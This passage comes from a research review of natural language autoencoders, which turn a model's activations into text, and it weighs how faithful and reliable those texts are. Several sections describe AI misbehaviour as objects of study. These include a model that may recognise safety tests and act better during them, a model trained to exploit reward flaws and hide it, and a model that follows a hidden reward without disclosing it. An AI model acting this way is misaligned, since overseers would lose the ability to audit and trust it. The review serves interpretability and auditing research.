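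The reconstructor therefore seems to depend mainly on a text's content, not its exact wording. Translation probably did little harm because the verbalizer had already selected the content. In the earlier experiments with Hindi, Arabic and other languages, asking for an explanation in English changed the evidence the model cited as well as the language.

The reconstruction test measures how much of an activation a short text preserves, which is only a rough guide to how much of the explanation it preserves. An activation also contains information about grammar and the next few words, so a text that omits this will score worse even if it keeps the reason for a decision. That reason may also account for so little of the variance that leaving it out barely affects the score.

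In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) used a published autoencoder for the model Qwen 2.5 7B to test which parts of the text matter for reconstruction. Paraphrasing the text did little damage, but removing the content words made reconstruction fail. Dingeto then replaced 1,517 specific claims with false ones, one at a time, and only about 2% of the replacements noticeably worsened the reconstruction. The true share is probably higher because the test isn't very sensitive, but reconstruction quality clearly depends much more on the gist of a text than on any particular fact.

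This is consistent with the finding that short summaries lose a lot. Each detail may contribute very little on its own, but a short summary leaves out most of them at once.

### False details, declining style and high cost

The verbalizer often invents details. Its text for the carrot couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket," which wasn't in the prompt. For a passage about Korean historical records, a verbalizer got the subject right but named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

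Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found this pattern more generally. Claims about the original text's themes were true more often than claims about its names or quotations, and even the false claims were usually related to the subject. A claim was also more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several neighboring tokens.

Deleting true claims worsened reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too unreliable for using the reconstructor to identify individual false claims. Reconstruction improved during training, but the share of false claims stayed about the same and the writing got steadily worse.

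Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), advises reading the texts for themes and confirming important findings in other ways. Claims about the model's reasoning are much harder to check than claims about the prompt, which readers can compare with the prompt itself.

The method also takes a lot of computation. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Each token in a conversation has its own activation, and describing each activation takes about 500 tokens. Describing a 10,000-token conversation would therefore take about five million tokens, which is a lot to generate and more than most people would want to read.

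One way to save money is to average the activations across a passage and describe only the average. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that this works for some information but not all. When a model had made up a fact, averaging made signs of the fabrication easier to detect, as long as the average included only tokens from the made-up passage. But averaging made it harder to find a secret word that appeared mainly in the description of one token.

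### Identifying a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that a successful round trip shows only that a text identifies an activation, not that it correctly describes what the activation does. They give the example of a state active for words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately," which a verbalizer describes as the model deciding to soften bad news. The words alone might be enough for the reconstructor to recover the activation. If so, the description of the model's purpose could be false or missing without affecting the score.

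In a related result, Denamganaï proves that even a perfect reconstruction score cannot rule out misleading text. If a verbalizer always swapped "rewarded" and "penalized," and the reconstructor learned to swap them back, the reconstructions would be just as accurate, but the text would mislead every human reader.

Dingeto observed private codes of this kind in small artificial models whose contents were fully known. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstructor came to rely on some false wording, but a second reconstructor, trained separately, mostly did not. The evidence from larger models is more reassuring. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of a code in their paraphrasing tests. Denamganaï found some private conventions in one model's autoencoder but not in another's.

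A text can fail to describe a state even if it isn't written in code. Denamganaï reports that other researchers began training an autoencoder with deliberately implausible summaries. It reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal one, but only about a tenth as many of its claims were plausible.

Denamganaï also tested how much the texts help a reader. For each conversation, a program wrote a true account and several false ones that differed from it by one or two claims. Various automatic readers then had to pick the true account. A score of 0% means a reader did no better than with shuffled evidence, and 100% is perfect.

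Readers scored 58% to 74% for Qwen 2.5 7B when the alternatives described other conversations. A language model that read the verbalizer's text scored only 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma 3 12B when the alternatives were close but false accounts of the same conversation. The same language model scored 92% to 100% when it read the conversation itself. The texts were good for identifying which conversation an activation came from, but did little to distinguish a true account of that conversation from a similar false one.

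### Do the editing experiments answer the objection?

If a verbalizer's words only identified a state, we might not expect changing their meaning to change the model's behavior predictably. The rhyme experiment is weak evidence on this point because the edited text contained the word "mouse," so the edit may just have made the model more likely to write that word.

A second editing experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoids this problem. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a formula in its instructions that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the verbalizer's text did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in that text and applied the difference to the model's activation, the model became much more likely to give an odd number.

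The edit didn't mention any particular number, so the model wasn't just repeating a word from it. The result also counts against a code that swaps "reward" and "penalty", because changing "reward" to "penalty" should then have made even numbers *more* attractive.

Šekrst and Geld accept that descriptive words can affect the reconstruction, but they point out that the score measures only how far the words move it toward the right activation. The change in the model's behavior showed that the edit mattered. They also suggest a weaker interpretation, that the model may have responded as it would to an instruction that even numbers are penalized. The experiment would then show that the edited state affects the choice, but not that the original state was a "belief" about rewards.

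Another reason for caution is that the edit adds something to the activation, so it could change the model's behavior even if the original text was wrong about what the activation contained. The behavior in this experiment also depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it with the publicly available version of the model.

The editing experiments show that some descriptions have the right kind of effect when tested, but they don't make untested descriptions trustworthy. Šekrst and Geld propose using the same procedure as a routine check. An auditor would edit a claim about what a state does and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the claim is unverified. If it does, the auditor can apply the difference to the model and see whether its behavior changes as the claim predicts. Since even the rhyme edit worked only half the time, a single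 failure would not prove a claim false.

### When nobody knows the right answer

Šekrst and Geld's objection matters most when a description can't be checked any other way. One example is a description suggesting that a model suspects it is being tested. This suspicion matters because the model might behave better in a safety test than in ordinary use. According to Anthropic, the verbalizer's texts showed signs of it on 26% of the problems in a popular coding test and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations.

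Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that these signs became less common when they made test prompts more realistic, and more common when they pushed the model's activations toward recognizing a test. This is good evidence that the texts respond to something relevant. But Šekrst and Geld note that a state representing "this prompt looks artificial" would respond the same way as a belief that "I am being tested." The method also missed some suspicion that the model stated openly. In one evaluation, suspicion appeared more often in the model's own responses than in the verbalizer's texts, probably because the researchers examined only 50 tokens from each long response.

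An experiment is easier to interpret when the researchers already know the answer. In one, they trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its responses, and to hide this. Automated auditors then tried to find out why the model had odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Without access to the training data, auditors that could use a natural language autoencoder succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for those with other tools.

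### Is the verbalizer describing the model, the input or its own knowledge?

A verbalizer's text can be accurate and still reveal nothing new about the model, because the verbalizer might recover the prompt from the activation and describe that, or answer from its own general knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026, first released in September 2025) tested two earlier methods for this problem. "Privileged information" in the title means information available from the model's internal state but not from its inputs and outputs.

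A language model was first given the original prompt instead of the activation and asked the same factual questions. The table shows the average accuracy.

| Model | Prompt only | Trained verbalizer | Untrained verbalizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 64% | 38% |
| Ministral 8B | 68% | 61% | 27% |

Reading the prompt worked at least as well as reading the activations, so these questions can't show that a verbalizer has access to anything inside the model.

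Li and colleagues then invented people and trained a model on facts about them that the verbalizer had never learned. When the facts fitted what a person's name suggested, the trained verbalizer named the right country 72% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 3% when the researchers shuffled the facts among the names, and to zero with entirely made-up names and countries.

In the reverse experiment, only the verbalizer learned about the invented people. It answered 12% to 45% of the questions correctly, depending on the topic, although the model it was supposed to describe had never learned the answers. Some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses, but any others must have come from the verbalizer's own training rather than from the activations.

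The problem could also affect natural language autoencoders, although the study didn't include them and a fact a model has learned may not be present in every activation. An autoencoder's verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model, so both have learned much the same facts, and it is hard to tell whether a text reflects what the verbalizer learned or what the target model learned.

Other experiments suggest that autoencoders do more than repeat the prompt. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) combines activations arithmetically. In a well-known example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" should give something close to "queen." Across four models, the verbalizer's output included the expected word in 80% to 87% of samples and almost never included the subtracted word. None of the prompts that produced the activations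 contained the expected word, so the verbalizer couldn't have copied it.

Bazzani and Mossing found that texts from an autoencoder can also reveal things the model fails to report. They asked Qwen3 8B to judge a writer's age, a writer's native language or the period of a book, using 32 versions of the question. With almost every version, it was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the original text. Qwen's activations evidently contained clues that it didn't use when asked directly. An outside reader could also get the information from the original text, since the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone.

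The results are worse for whether a particular influence changed the answer, the question that matters most in explaining a decision. Bazzani and Mossing tested this with misleading hints. Neither longer training nor a better autoencoder made the texts better at showing whether a hint had caused a wrong answer. The researchers suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

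Denamganaï's results point to a different explanation. In a similar test on two other models, a simple statistical classifier could detect the hint's influence in the activation, but the verbalizer's texts never mentioned the hint. In those models, at least, the texts left out information that the activation contained. The reward may explain the omission, since it favors only details that help to rebuild the activation.

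### Attempts to reduce invention

The most direct remedy is to reward accuracy as well as reconstruction. Bazzani and Mossing had a language model check the verbalizer's claims, and rewarded true, specific claims more than false ones. When they used this reward throughout training, false claims fell, but mainly because the texts became vague. For a passage about a Korean language event, the ordinary verbalizer named the wrong universities, while the one trained for accuracy wrote only that it was probably some kind of university event.

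Adding the reward for only the last 50 of 550 rounds of training gave better results. Claims became substantially more accurate, and the texts became only slightly vaguer. The main drawback was that the verbalizer became less sensitive to concepts the researchers had added to an activation.

This reward covers only claims that can be checked against the prompt or its likely continuations. It neither rewards nor penalizes claims about the model's inner state, so the texts could become more accurate about the prompt without becoming more accurate about the model's reasons. Longer training isn't a reliable solution either. As it continued, reconstruction kept improving, but the texts became less likely to reveal how the model had solved a math problem or when a book was written.

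Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, use two models to answer questions about an activation. The first reconstructs the original text from the activation without seeing the question, and the second answers using only that reconstruction. A user can read the reconstruction to see where an answer came from. The researchers then trained the first model further by comparing better and worse reconstructions.

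They tested the method on short summaries of patients' medical notes. The table compares it with three verbalizers that answer questions directly from activations.

| Method | Correct name | Invented name | Correct age, within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three question-answering verbalizers | 1–9% | 87–99% | 32–39% |
| Reconstruction, before further training | 0% | 6% | 49% |
| Reconstruction, after further training | 3% | 10% | 27% |

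The new method almost never recovered the right name, but it usually omitted the name rather than inventing one. That is better for a doctor, who can look up a missing name but may not notice a false one. Further training made the method more accurate on a patient's main complaint but less accurate on age and sex. Like the accuracy reward, this approach focuses on recovering the input. It can describe a model's input more faithfully, but it isn't designed to reveal why the model made a decision.

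Dingeto proposes changing the model being explained instead of the verbalizer. During training, an added task rewards the model for keeping chosen facts easy to read from its activations. In small artificial models, verbalizers described these facts almost perfectly and the private codes disappeared. In Pythia 160M, a real but small language model, the verbalizer described the chosen content correctly less than half the time.

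However, a simple classifier could now check the verbalizer's claims about this content. It scored a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, up from 82% without the special training. When Dingeto edited the texts to include false claims while keeping the reconstruction score high, the classifier still succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 51% for an ordinary model, no better than guessing. Developers can therefore verify part of an explanation without trusting the text, but they have to choose the facts before training, so the method can't check a reason that nobody anticipated.
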